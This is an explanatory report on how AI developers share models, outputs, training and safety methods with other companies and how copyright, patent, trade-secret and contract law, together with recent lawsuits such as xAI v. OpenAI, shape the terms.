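# How AI developers share frontier models and safety methods with other companies, and how intellectual property law shapes the terms

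## What developers share, and with whom

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models. Few companies build them. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in the United States, and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with contributions from more than a hundred experts. The developer must then decide who else may use the model, and in what form. Many developers keep the model on machines they control and charge for each query. Some also provide a copy to a business partner or post one online for anyone to download.

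Developers share knowledge as well as models, including safety methods, which are the techniques, tools, tests and findings that help make a model behave as intended or detect when it does not. Rivals, outside testers and the public all receive some of these methods. Economists use the term "technology transfer" for the movement of usable technical knowledge between organisations, whether by licence, investment, staff or disclosure. They have studied it in older industries for decades.

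### What there is to share

A language model turns text into numbers, puts them through many layers of arithmetic, and predicts what text should come next. The weights are the billions of numbers that determine how each layer transforms its input. During training, software processes enormous quantities of text and adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions. *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) compares a model's code to a building's blueprint and its weights to the furniture. This perhaps understates the importance of the weights, since anyone who has them can run and alter the model, and the files that store them can be copied like any others.

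Most users receive a model's answers rather than its weights. They can keep those answers, publish them or build them into a product. Both Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement give the customer ownership of the answers. The developer can refuse further requests but has no practical way to recall answers it has already given.

Distillation is the training of one model on the outputs of another. Someone sends a strong model many prompts, collects the responses and trains a second model to respond in the same way. The second model gains some of the first one's ability, and no one needs access to the first one's weights. Developers differ over whether to allow this. Anthropic forbids customers to use its service to train competing models without its approval, and OpenAI forbids them, with some exceptions, to use its outputs to develop competing models.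 DeepSeek expressly permits distillation from its R1 model, as Nobel and colleagues point out.

A reasoning trace is the intermediate text that a model produces while working towards an answer. A user who can read it can look for the step where an answer went wrong. A competitor who collects enough traces can train a model on worked solutions instead of only final answers. Developers cannot take back traces, or answers, once a user has saved them, so they must decide whether to show traces at all. Nobel and colleagues, citing OpenAI's documentation as of August 2025, report that the company chose to withhold the raw text.

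A model's code consists mainly of inference code, which defines the model's structure and runs it after training, and training code, which governs how it learns from data. A recipient who has the inference code but not the weights can study the model's design but cannot run the trained model. Training code is more useful to a rival, but only if the rival has comparable data and computing power. A developer can stop distributing code it has published, but copies will remain in circulation.

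Training methods are harder to define. They include the choice and order of the data, the settings, and the knowledge of what failed, much of which staff carry in their heads. A recipient can apply this knowledge to its own models without holding any of the original developer's files. Anthropic's terms oblige each side to destroy the other's confidential information on request, but this doesn't erase what an engineer remembers. Developers may guard methods more closely than weights. The French company Mistral, for example, released the weights of its Mistral 7B model but declined to give details of the training or the data, citing competition.

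A safety method may be a test for dangerous knowledge, a way of training a model to refuse certain requests, or a finding about how models deceive their testers. The recipient can use it on its own models without access to the developer's. Publishing a safety method also cannot be undone. Safety methods are not clearly separate from training methods, because a technique that makes a model follow instructions reliably also makes it a better product. A developer that gives such a technique away may lose a commercial advantage.

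### The steps of access

Bengio and colleagues describe seven levels of access, from models that a developer keeps entirely to itself to models whose weights, data and code anyone may use without restriction. They do not include a level for weights that a chosen partner holds on its own machines, which is a commercially important arrangement. Adding that level and merging the finer gradations of openness gives four levels.

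| Step | Where the weights are | What the recipient can do | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted queries | Machines of the developer or its cloud partner | Send prompts and keep the answers | Monitor, limit, update or end access |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Machines of the developer or its cloud partner | Adjust the model within the options on offer | Monitor, limit, update or end access |
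| Weights on a partner's machines | The partner's own machines | Run the model, and perhaps inspect or alter it | Enforce the contract and any technical locks |
| Public release | Anywhere | Run, alter and pass on the model, subject to any licence | Publish a new version; pursue breaches of the licence |

With hosted access, customers send queries to a model while the developer keeps the weights and many controls over the model's use. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists among these controls the ability to spot unusual activity, investigate abuse, update safeguards and withdraw the model. Anthropic's contract allows it to suspend a customer that it reasonably believes is breaking its usage rules, and to end the arrangement without giving a reason on 30 days' notice. Under OpenAI's agreement, the customer's rights stop as soon as the contract ends. In both cases, the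 developer can cut off access without the customer's cooperation.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, on a smaller set of examples, to suit a particular job. *Federated Foundation Language Model Post-Training Should Focus on Open-Source Models* (2025) explains that a hosted customer can do this only with the options the provider exposes. One common option is an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the customer trains while the original ones stay fixed. The hosted customer still needs the provider to run the fine-tuned model. Someone who has downloaded the model's weights can use any fine-tuning method, including retraining the whole model.

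The third step can look like the first from outside. Suppose a cloud company runs a developer's model in its own data centres and sells queries to the public. The public has hosted access, while the cloud company has the weights on its machines. What the company can do with them depends on the contract and on any encryption or access controls the two have agreed. If the relationship breaks down, the developer can demand that the company delete the weights, but it has to rely on the company, an auditor or a court to make sure that happens.

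Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, usually under a public licence. The terms of these licences vary. DeepSeek allows commercial use and any modification of R1. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 prohibited certain uses and required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to obtain a separate licence. Nobel and colleagues say these conditions mean Llama is not open source. Many open-weight releases also leave out the training data and training code.

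Open weights let users run a model on their own devices, keep sensitive data in-house and adapt the model to languages that large companies neglect, but the developer loses all control over downloaded copies. Bengio and colleagues note that sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which stops casual users, but that a determined person can find a copy elsewhere. They add that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models and that a developer cannot make users install a corrected version.

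Outside testers use different terms for access, based on how much of a model a person can see. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) distinguishes black-box access, where the tester sees only outputs, from grey-box access, which gives a limited view of the internal workings, and white-box access, which includes the weights, training data and development documents. A developer can decide how much access to give separately from how many people get it. For example, it could give one tester white-box access for a short period while every paying customer has only black-box access.

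A developer that hosts a model, including one a customer has fine-tuned, can enforce its terms by cutting off access. Once it transfers the weights, it depends much more on the recipient's good behaviour and on the law.

### Who receives it

Ownership affects how much that dependence matters. An affiliate is a company linked to the developer by ownership, such as a subsidiary or parent. One example is Anthropic Ireland, Limited, which signs Anthropic's terms with business customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Business customers elsewhere sign with the American company. A parent that shares technology with a subsidiary can give it orders and replace its managers, and any profit stays in the group.

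An equity partner is a company that holds a minority stake in the developer and also licenses, hosts or sells its models, as Microsoft does with OpenAI. Its interests only partly overlap with the developer's. It gains when the developer's shares rise in value, but it may also sell its own models, and the minority stake gives neither company control over the other.

Everyone else is an unaffiliated party, meaning a customer, licensee, rival, tester or member of the public with no ownership link to the developer. Apple, which licenses Google's Gemini models, is unaffiliated with Google, and so is a two-person start-up that pays for queries by credit card. The developer cannot give either of them orders and must rely on its contract, its legal rights and whatever technical controls it has kept.

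The ordinary contracts for hosted access also govern sharing within the customer's corporate group. OpenAI lets a customer's affiliates use the customer's account, makes the customer liable for everything they do there, and allows confidential information to pass to affiliates that need it and have accepted a duty to keep it secret. Anthropic's list of permitted recipients of confidential information includes employees, agents and advisers, but not affiliates.

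### Four legal tools

Patents, copyright, trade secrets and contracts are the main legal means by which a developer can protect what it shares.

A patent gives its owner the exclusive right to exploit an invention, generally for 20 years from the filing date and only in the country or region that granted it. In return, the applicant must disclose the invention in enough detail for a person of ordinary skill in the field to replicate it, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* on patents from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency.

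Copyright protects an original work, such as a computer program, from the moment its author fixes it in a tangible form, and gives the author the exclusive right to copy, adapt and distribute it. The U.S. Copyright Office's *What is Copyright?* explains that copyright requires a human author and protects expression, not ideas or methods. It is uncertain whether copyright covers model weights.

A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Under the U.S. Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), theft, bribery and breach of a duty of secrecy are improper ways to obtain a trade secret, but reverse engineering and independent discovery are not.

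Lumen Learning's *What is a Contract?* briefly defines a contract as a promise that the law will enforce. A contract generally binds only the parties to it, so someone who obtains a model's answers from one of the developer's customers has usually made no promise to the developer.

An owner cannot protect the same information with both a patent and trade secrecy, because a patent requires publication. WIPO's *Frequently Asked Questions* on trade secrets confirms that several parties can hold the same secret, provided that others in the field do not know it. A developer can therefore share weights with a partner under a duty of confidence and still treat them as a trade secret. If it posts them for public download, it gives up trade secret protection for the weights, though it may keep protection for the methods that produced them.

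A buyer has to see secret information to judge what it is worth, and by then the buyer already has it. WIPO recommends signing a confidentiality agreement before any such disclosure. In its guidance on patents, WIPO also argues that without intellectual property rights, transfers of technology would be "difficult if not impossible", because each side would fear that the other might "run away with the invention". It argues this from logic and cites no data. DeepSeek released R1 on terms that allow almost anyone to copy and distil it, which shows at least that some owners will share without trying to keep others out.

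Still, the fear is reasonable, and its strength should depend on how far a jurisdiction's statutes and enforcement let an owner prevent copying or recover the loss from it. According to WIPO, trade secret protection differs significantly from country to country and is generally weak compared with patent protection.

An owner whom the law protects poorly might share less, share only with companies it controls, or share in a form that is harder to copy. For an AI developer, the third option would mean selling a model's answers while keeping its weights private, or showing the answers while hiding the reasoning. An owner could also combine these responses, for instance by giving weights to a subsidiary and hosted access to everyone else. This idea is hard to test because a developer might make the same choices under perfect legal protection. Charging by the query is a good business, governments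 restrict who may receive some technology, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* argues for hosting as a way to prevent misuse, without appealing to intellectual property.

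## Which legal rights cover weights, outputs and training methods

Software companies usually control their products through copyright. They license a program on conditions, and a customer who breaks those conditions infringes the copyright. But in the United States, copyright may not protect either part of an AI model that users can obtain, the outputs or, if the developer releases them, the weights. The legal scholars Henderson and Lemley (2024) argue this for each component in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*.

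### Outputs and weights without an author

US copyright requires a human author, so it does not cover outputs that a machine alone produces. A federal appeals court confirmed this rule in 2025 in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. In 2023 guidance, the Copyright Office compared a prompt to the instructions a client gives a commissioned artist. If a user asks a model for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare, the model determines the rhymes and the words, so copyright does not protect the poem. A user who rewrites or arranges the material can claim copyright in that contribution.

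The developer has an even weaker claim to authorship of an output than the user, since it does not choose the prompt. If anyone owns part of an output, it is probably the user. Contracts that assign outputs to customers therefore transfer very little, and OpenAI's consumer terms reflect this by assigning the company's interest "if any".

Henderson and Lemley extend this reasoning to weights. Engineers choose the data and the training method, but an automated and partly random process then sets billions of numbers, and no person decides what any one of them should be. The engineers' role resembles that of a client who commissions an artist, and may be even more remote. A developer claiming copyright in weights would also have to overcome an objection unrelated to authorship. The Copyright Act excludes any "procedure, process, system, method of operation", whatever form it takes, and weights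 amount to a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

The main counter-argument is an analogy with ordinary software. Programmers write source code that people can read, and a compiler translates it into object code, the ones and zeros that a machine runs. In *Apple v. Franklin* (1983), an appeals court held that copying object code infringes copyright even though people cannot read it. Someone who takes a model's weights also copies a whole file exactly, whereas the defendants who won by arguing that they had copied only functional material had generally taken a fragment, such as an interface. Henderson and Lemley reply that weights, unlike object code, are not a translation of something a person wrote.

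Photography is a better analogy for the developer. A camera records an image mechanically, yet in 1884 the Supreme Court upheld the copyright in a portrait of Oscar Wilde because the photographer had chosen the pose, costume and light. Developers make similar choices when they write example answers, rank responses and decide what tone a model should take. Henderson and Lemley accept that researchers can train a model to express a particular political viewpoint, but they consider this control too abstract to support a copyright claim. That seems right for most training, which aims at performance and which nobody directs in detail. It is less obviously right for the later training that shapes how a model expresses itself. Henderson and Lemley argue by analogy and cite no ruling on who owns weights, so a court could still disagree.

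In 2023 Meta acted as though it had a copyright in the weights of its Llama model. It sent unofficial repositories that hosted the model takedown notices under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which lets copyright owners ask websites to remove infringing copies. Meta gave up as copies spread and recipients contested the notices.

### Code and training data

Copyright fits code better than any other component because people write it, but code that a model writes has the same authorship problem as any other output. An owner who sues must prove that the copyright is valid and that the defendant copied protected expression. Protection for code that employees write lasts 95 years from publication, far longer than the code will be useful.

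The copyright in inference code gives a developer little control over its model, because the code is fairly simple and anyone who has the weights can usually run them with a different program. If a developer deliberately made its weights incompatible with other software, competitors could work out the format and write software that reads it. Henderson and Lemley expect courts to allow this, because the Supreme Court held in *Google v. Oracle* (2021) that Google's copying of a software interface was fair use. Developers protect training code mainly by not publishing it.

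Copyright in a collection of training data covers only creative selection and arrangement. The Supreme Court refused to protect a telephone directory in *Feist v. Rural* (1991) because listing every subscriber in alphabetical order involved no creativity. Gathering whatever is available on the web and filtering it automatically is not much more creative. The developer also rarely owns the copyright in the text it gathers.

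A developer could in theory train a model to memorise text it owns, and then claim that the weights are a copy of that text. Henderson and Lemley doubt that any developer would try this. Authors and publishers are suing AI companies on the theory that models contain copies of their work, and the companies deny it.

### Architecture and methods: publish or keep secret

Copyright covers the wording of a research paper that describes a new architecture (the design of a model's layers), but the developer needs a patent to stop readers from building a model with that architecture.

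A patent applicant must show that the invention is new, useful and not obvious, and US courts also reject claims to abstract ideas. In *Recentive v. Fox* (2025), the appeals court that hears patent cases held that applying established machine-learning methods to a new kind of data does not qualify for a patent. A new architecture has a better chance. In 2019, for example, the US Patent Office granted Google a patent on the transformer, the design that today's language models are based on.

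A patent requires publication so that competitors know what to avoid while it is in force and anyone can learn how to use the invention after it expires. The US patent office generally publishes an application 18 months after filing, whether or not it later grants the patent. An applicant can keep the invention secret by withdrawing the application early enough to prevent publication. Once the application is published, that secrecy is lost even if the office rejects it.

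A patent gives its owner exclusive rights in exchange for publishing the invention, which is often a bad deal for a training method. Rivals in every country can read the patent, but it binds them only in the countries that granted it. They also train their models in private, so the owner can't see whether they are using the method. One major advantage of a patent over secrecy is that it stops rivals from using the method even if they invent it independently. A patent ends when its term runs out, the owner stops paying renewal fees, or a court finds it invalid. The same considerations apply to safety methods. A patent would let a developer publish a safety method and still charge competitors for using it.

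### What a trade secret requires

Trade secrecy is the most plausible remaining protection for a developer's unreleased weights and most of its methods. OpenAI's *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025), from its dispute with Elon Musk's xAI, sets out what an owner must show under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. The owner must have a valid trade secret and have taken reasonable steps to protect it, and the defendant must have misappropriated it. Misappropriation means acquiring the secret by improper means, or disclosing or using it without consent. The defendant must also have known, or had reason to know, of the wrongdoing.

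An owner has to identify its trade secret clearly enough for the defendant to respond. In its amended complaint of October 2025, for example, xAI claimed the source code and architecture of its Grok model, its training processes and safety-tuning protocols, the design of its computing clusters, and its methods for cabling and cooling data centres. To show that it had taken reasonable steps to keep these secret, xAI pointed to confidentiality agreements, access limited to a small group, multi-factor authentication, monitoring of unusual downloads, and certificates in which departing staff confirmed that they had returned or deleted everything. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, part of a series on the case by the American law firm Beck Reed Riden, describes the complaint.

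Publication ends a trade secret because the secret's value lies in competitors not knowing it. If an employee posts the weights online, the developer can sue the employee, but once the information is generally known, the developer can no longer enforce the secret against anyone else. A law that compels disclosure could have the same effect, as xAI argues in *xAI v. Bonta*, its challenge to a California statute on training data.

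A developer that shares weights under a duty of confidence keeps its trade secret, because the law requires only reasonable steps to protect it. If a partner breaches that duty by passing the weights on, the developer can sue the partner and anyone who took the weights knowing of the breach. But a public leak by any one recipient can end the trade secret protection altogether, so each additional partner adds risk.

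Hosted access keeps a model's weights secret but lets users see its outputs. Trade secret law permits reverse engineering, which means working out how a product functions by studying it, so a developer that wants to forbid this needs a contract.

### Contracts where there is no copyright

Contracts also offer developers uncertain protection. As of 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued for damages or an injunction under its terms of use, although some had suspended accounts. They attribute the lack of lawsuits more to legal uncertainty than to the cost of suing.

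Contract law in the United States is state law, and the federal Copyright Act overrides, or preempts, state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), an appeals court held that a contract is not equivalent to copyright because it binds only the parties who agreed to it, and many courts follow that ruling. The federal appeals court in New York disagreed in *Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius ran a website of song lyrics it did not own, with terms that forbade visitors to copy them, and accused Google of copying its transcriptions. The court rejected the claim because Genius was using a contract to control copying, which copyright law governs.

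A developer that forbids customers from training competing models on its outputs is in much the same position as Genius, since it too lacks a copyright in the material. Henderson and Lemley think such terms are bad policy and would probably fail in New York. A court that follows *ProCD* could still enforce them. Even then, they would not bind a competitor that found the outputs in a public dataset and never agreed to the terms. Developers have a further reason not to sue, because many of them train on web pages whose terms forbid copying, and a ruling that such terms are enforceable could be used against them.

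### xAI v. OpenAI

xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, relied on trade secrecy when it sued OpenAI in September 2025. Eight of its engineers and executives had left for OpenAI at around the same time. xAI alleged that two engineers, Xuechen Li and Jimmy Fraiture, had copied its source code while they were arranging to move. According to the complaint, an OpenAI recruiter sent Li a link to what xAI believed was a cloud storage location, and the next day Li uploaded the code to a personal cloud account. Fraiture allegedly copied code and internal documents to his own device. xAI argued that OpenAI had induced the thefts, since the same recruiter had been in touch with several of the leavers over the encrypted messaging app Signal.

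OpenAI replied in its motion that the link led to human-resources paperwork and that Li had never worked for OpenAI. It added that, by xAI's own account, Fraiture had deleted the files before starting his new job.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case on 24 February 2026 but allowed xAI to try again. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides whether they would amount to a valid claim. Lin found that xAI's allegations did not, writing that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI", as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) reported. xAI had described what its employees did before they left, but had not alleged that OpenAI received the files, used them, or made anyone's job conditional on bringing them.

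Some states let an employer argue that a former employee in a similar new job will inevitably use what he knows. California rejects this theory because it would work like a ban on joining a competitor, which the state does not enforce. In its separate lawsuit against Li, xAI had won a temporary order that kept him from working at OpenAI, and OpenAI then withdrew its offer. Beck Reed Riden points out that this early success counted against xAI, because Li never started at OpenAI and so there was no basis for inferring that the company had used anything he took.

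xAI asked for six months to look for more evidence. Lin refused, on the ground that a plaintiff must investigate before it sues. The new complaint, filed in March, concentrated on a presentation that Li allegedly gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. In it, xAI said, he disclosed techniques behind Grok 4 for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, and for other late stages of training. According to Stempel (2026), in *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, xAI claimed that OpenAI was lagging in these areas and wanted the secrets for its next update to ChatGPT. OpenAI had earlier denied that the presentation took place.

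Lin dismissed this version on 15 June 2026, this time without leave to amend. Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later* explains her two main reasons. First, xAI had not shown that OpenAI knew, or should have known, that it was hearing trade secrets. xAI relied on a slide marked "confidential", but the word could have referred to the recruitment process, and confidential information is not always a trade secret. Second, even if Li disclosed secrets, OpenAI had only listened, and acquiring a secret under the statute requires active conduct. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) also quotes Lin's concern that a ruling for xAI could "expose employers to liability any time they inquire about a candidate's past work".

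xAI gave notice of appeal on 13 July, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI seeks $1M in fees, accuses xAI of bad-faith trade secrets suit* (2026). On the same day OpenAI asked for $1,041,859.90 in legal fees, arguing that xAI had sued in bad faith. Lin turned this down on 30 September. As Konnath (2026), in *OpenAI Loses $1M Fee Award After Defeating SpaceXAI Suit*, reported, she found that the allegations had fallen short without being objectively specious.

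Apple's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in July 2026 in the same federal district as xAI's, concerns consumer hardware, but it includes the kind of allegations that xAI's seems to have lacked. According to Mondaq, Apple alleges that one of its former engineers downloaded dozens of files from its network while working for OpenAI, and that OpenAI's hardware chief told candidates to bring "actual parts" to interviews. OpenAI denies wrongdoing. The Straits Times' *OpenAI vows not to use trade secrets allegedly taken from Apple* reports that at a hearing on 14 October the judge said he was "highly likely" to grant an injunction, and that OpenAI agreed not to use the alleged secrets while the case continues.

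### Proving that a rival's model used a secret

The xAI case ended before anyone had to show that a stolen technique had influenced an OpenAI model. In other industries, the finished product often contains evidence of copying. When the software company Autodesk sued a rival, it could point to identical bugs in the two products. In *WeRide v. Kun Huang* (2019), a case closer to AI, the self-driving car company WeRide accused its former chief executive and its former head of hardware of taking source code to a start-up called AllRide. An expert testified that nobody could have independently built what AllRide demonstrated only ten weeks after one of the men left. AllRide had also mounted its radar in the same unusual place on the roof, the position WeRide's code would require. The court granted a preliminary injunction.

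Language models offer fewer clues of this sort. Beck Reed Riden notes that AI companies release new capabilities constantly, so a sudden improvement is weak evidence of theft. The firm also stresses that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have admitted that nobody fully understands how these models work inside. This probably matters less than it seems for proving use, because people can check a company's code repositories, training logs and internal messages for signs that its engineers followed a stolen recipe, without understanding the resulting weights. The difficulty of interpreting the weights is a bigger obstacle when the owner has to show how much of the model's performance, and so how much of the rival's profit, came from the secret.

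In a US lawsuit, each side must hand over relevant documents during discovery, which normally follows the motion to dismiss. An owner therefore needs some evidence of misappropriation before it can demand the files that would contain the best evidence. Infobae's *Un juez ordenó a OpenAI entregarle a Apple sus registros de contratación* (2026) reports that the judge ordered OpenAI to give Apple its interview records early but refused early access to its research on metal finishes, power management and batteries, though Apple may make narrower requests.

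### How the United States, the EU, the UK and China differ

All four jurisdictions define a trade secret in much the same way. They differ more in what an owner can recover and how the owner can prove its case.

| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main trade-secret law | Defend Trade Secrets Act 2016, alongside state laws | Directive 2016/943, through national laws | Trade Secrets Regulations 2018, alongside the older action for breach of confidence | Anti-Unfair Competition Law, revised in 2025 |
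| Damages | Owner's loss and defendant's gain; up to twice that again for wilful and malicious conduct | Based on actual harm, or a royalty; no duty on member states to offer punitive damages | Based on actual harm, or a royalty | Loss or gain; up to five times the amount in serious, malicious cases |
| Special right in databases | None | 15 years, for makers based in the EU | 15 years, for makers based in the UK | None, but the law bars taking data by fraud or by defeating technical protections |
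| Obtaining proof | Broad discovery, usually after a motion to dismiss | Varies by country, generally narrower | Disclosure, and search orders in strong cases | Burden of proof can shift to the defendant |

The European database right protects investment in a database, whether or not the database is creative. Under Directive 96/9, a maker who shows substantial investment in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents can prevent others from extracting a substantial part of them. A carefully assembled training set might qualify, although American developers would have to hold the right through a European company. Weights probably would not qualify, because the directive defines a database as a collection of independent items that a user can access individually, and a single weight has no meaning without the others.

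The EU's trade secrets directive lets an owner act against goods that benefit significantly from a stolen secret. This could cover a model trained with a stolen method, if courts count a hosted model as goods. The directive also lets people reverse engineer a product they lawfully hold, unless a valid contractual duty forbids it. US courts disagree about whether contractual bans on reverse engineering are enforceable.

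British copyright law is more promising for developers than American law. The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 gives 50 years of protection to computer-generated works that have no human author, and treats whoever made the necessary arrangements for the work's creation as its author. A developer could argue that its weights are such a work, but it is unclear how this protection fits with the requirement that a work be original. In 2024 the government opened a consultation on whether to abolish this protection.

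China has gone furthest in easing the owner's burden of proof. If the owner offers initial evidence that it protected its information, that the defendant had access to it, and that the defendant's information is substantially the same, the defendant must prove that it did not misappropriate anything. In 2024 the Supreme People's Court ordered the carmaker WM Motor to pay its competitor Geely about 640 million yuan, including punitive damages, in a case that began when about 40 Geely staff moved to WM. xAI's complaint also began after a group of staff left, but it failed before discovery.

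A Chinese court has also protected weights directly. In 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court upheld a ruling against the company behind the camera app B612 for using the structure and parameters of a cartoon-filter model belonging to Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app. The court relied on unfair-competition law, so Douyin did not need a copyright. The claimants in both cases were Chinese companies, so neither ruling shows how a foreign developer would fare.

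The table below sets out the position of each component under US law, from the developer's side.

| Component | Copyright | Patent | Trade secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Doubtful: no human sets the numbers, and they are functional | Unlikely for the numbers; possible for the method that produced them | Yes, until public release or a public leak |
| Outputs | None for the developer | No | No, once customers have them |
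| Reasoning traces | None for the developer | No | Arguable while the developer hides them |
| Code | Yes, where people wrote it | Possible for the method it carries out | Yes, until publication |
| Training data | Only for creative selection or arrangement | No | Yes, for data and filtering choices that are not public |
| Architecture | No | Yes, if new, not obvious and more than an abstract idea | Yes, until someone publishes it; no protection against independent discovery |
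| Training methods | No | Same tests as architecture, but infringement is hard to detect | Yes, on the same terms as architecture |
| Safety methods | No, apart from the wording of papers and the code of tools | Same tests as architecture | Yes, until the developer shares them without a duty of confidence |

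## Why weak legal protection should change who receives a technology

An American developer that shares its weights or training methods relies mainly on trade secret law and contracts to protect them, and it may struggle to prove that a recipient has violated either. Owners of older technologies had similar trouble, and since the 1960s economists have studied why such owners might share less, and mainly with companies they control.

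### Arrow's disclosure problem

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, identified two obstacles to selling information. First, a buyer has to see information to judge it, and by then has no reason to pay, which is why WIPO recommends confidentiality agreements. Second, any one buyer can reproduce the information at almost no cost, which ends the seller's monopoly. The owner can avoid both problems by using the information only in its own business, but Arrow pointed out that other companies may be able to make better use of it.

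Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI Agreements*, model the first obstacle as a game between an inventor and an investor. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that an invention would be worth 100 with the investor's backing and 40 to the inventor working alone. Once the inventor reveals it, the investor can take it without paying. The inventor expects this and reveals nothing, so together they forgo 60. Stephenson and colleagues propose secure hardware as a substitute for legal protection, at least for secrets below a certain value.

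Hosted access avoids much of this problem for AI models, because a customer can try a model for a few dollars without receiving its weights. A training method is harder to try before buying, because an engineer who explains it well enough for a buyer to judge it has already disclosed much of it. xAI accused Xuechen Li of doing roughly this in his presentation to OpenAI.

A seller with a secure legal right to its information could reveal it freely and sue anyone who used it without paying. Arrow doubted that the law could ever fully provide such a right. Courts have great difficulty defining an item of information and telling it apart from similar ones, products reveal some of the knowledge behind them, and staff take what they know to other employers. Partial protection may still help. The law professor Camilla Hrdy describes the conventional view that, without trade secret law, companies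 might share less and waste money guarding their secrets.

### When innovators profit

Arrow's argument concerns the sale of an idea, but most inventors also need factories, distributors or service staff to make money from one. In *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of a 1986 paper, Teece asks why imitators so often end up with the profits. One of his examples is the British company EMI, which introduced the CAT scanner to the United States in 1973, lost its lead within six years and left the business within eight. Competitors could take the scanner apart and copy its essential features. Hospitals also needed training and servicing that EMI was not equipped to provide, while its competitors General Electric and Technicare already sold and serviced medical equipment.

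Teece explains such outcomes with two factors. Appropriability is how well an innovator can capture the profits from its innovation, which depends on the law and on how easy the technology is to copy. Complementary assets are whatever else a company needs to bring the innovation to market. Some are generic, such as the machinery that makes running shoes, and an innovator can hire them from many suppliers. Others are specialised, and the few companies that own them can demand a large share of the profits.

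Teece advises the innovator to license if protection is strong and the complementary assets are generic. If protection is weak and the innovator depends on specialised assets, he advises owning them, or buying a minority stake if the innovator is short of cash. Licensing is dangerous then, because a partner that has the specialised assets and can copy the technology may become a stronger competitor than the innovator.

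Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj (2024), in *Old Moats for New Models*, apply both factors to generative AI, where the complementary assets include specialised infrastructure that established companies control. A cloud company with data centres, business customers and its own AI researchers closely resembles Teece's dangerous partner. However, the cloud company usually buys a stake in the developer, which is the reverse of the investment Teece advised.

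Teece also describes a way to license a technology while keeping some control over it. Many petrochemical processes depend on a catalyst whose important properties come from its physical structure. A licensee cannot work out how to make the catalyst by analysing it, so it must keep buying from the innovator. If the licensee breaks the contract, the innovator can stop supplying the catalyst, and the plant may have to close. A developer that hosts its model has similar power over its customers.

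### Keeping the technology inside the company

Internalisation theory explains why companies do some things themselves instead of buying and selling on the market. Buckley and Casson (2020), in *The Internalization Theory of the Multinational Enterprise*, apply it to knowledge, which is expensive to license. They expect companies to set up their own foreign subsidiaries where intellectual property rights are weak, and to license more to independent firms where rights are strong. They consider this prediction mostly correct.

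A subsidiary is not completely safe, though. Markusen (1998), in *Contracts, Intellectual Property Rights, and Multinational Investment in Developing Countries*, models local managers who learn a multinational's technology and can leave to start a rival. Norman (2001), in *Internalization Revisited*, objects more generally that earlier theorists compared risky dealings with outsiders to an idealised company in which nobody behaves opportunistically.

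In Norman's model, a company can license its product to a foreign firm or hire a local manager to run a subsidiary. The licensee can cut costs by lowering quality, and does not have to compensate the licensor for damage to the licensor's reputation at home. The manager needs permission to change the product, but has less reason to look for improvements, since the parent can take most of the benefit. Norman concludes that ownership is better when a company's advantage lies in its knowledge and its reputation is at stake, and that licensing is better when the foreign partner can do little to change the product or when its changes have little effect on the licensor's home market.

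By these criteria, a developer should be reluctant to license weights. If a partner removed the model's safeguards, the public would probably blame the developer for what the altered model did. Ownership matters less with hosted access, because the customer can change little about the model.

### A simple model

The choice of recipient can be reduced to one formula:

gain = F − p(1 − r)L

Here F is the fee, or the profit the group earns when the recipient is an affiliate. The chance that the transfer leads to copying is p, and L is the developer's loss from that copying. The share of L that the developer can expect to recover through the law is r, which combines the odds of winning with the size of the award. A developer with a one in four chance of recovering 80% of its loss has an r of 0.2.

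The figures below are invented, with L set at 100.

| Arrangement | F | p | Gain if r = 0.2 | Gain if r = 0.5 | Gain if r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | 20 | 0.1 | 12 | 15 | 18 |
| Weights to an affiliate | 35 | 0.2 | 19 | 25 | 31 |
| Weights to an unaffiliated company | 50 | 0.5 | 10 | 25 | 40 |

The unaffiliated company pays the most, perhaps because it has customers whom the developer cannot reach. But when r is 0.2, the expected loss from dealing with it is 0.5 × 0.8 × 100, or 40, which leaves a gain of only 10, and the affiliate is the best choice. The two are equally profitable at r = 0.5, and above that the developer does better with the unaffiliated company. Stronger protection makes every arrangement more profitable, especially where copying is most likely. A developer with no suitable affiliate would host the model when r is below 0.25 and license the weights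 when r is higher.

The result depends heavily on L. If copying would cost the developer 200 instead of 100, the affiliate and the unaffiliated company tie at r = 0.75. If it would cost 1,000, they tie at r = 0.95, a level of recovery that few legal systems are likely to offer. Under the same law, a developer might therefore license an older model to an unaffiliated company and keep its best one to itself.

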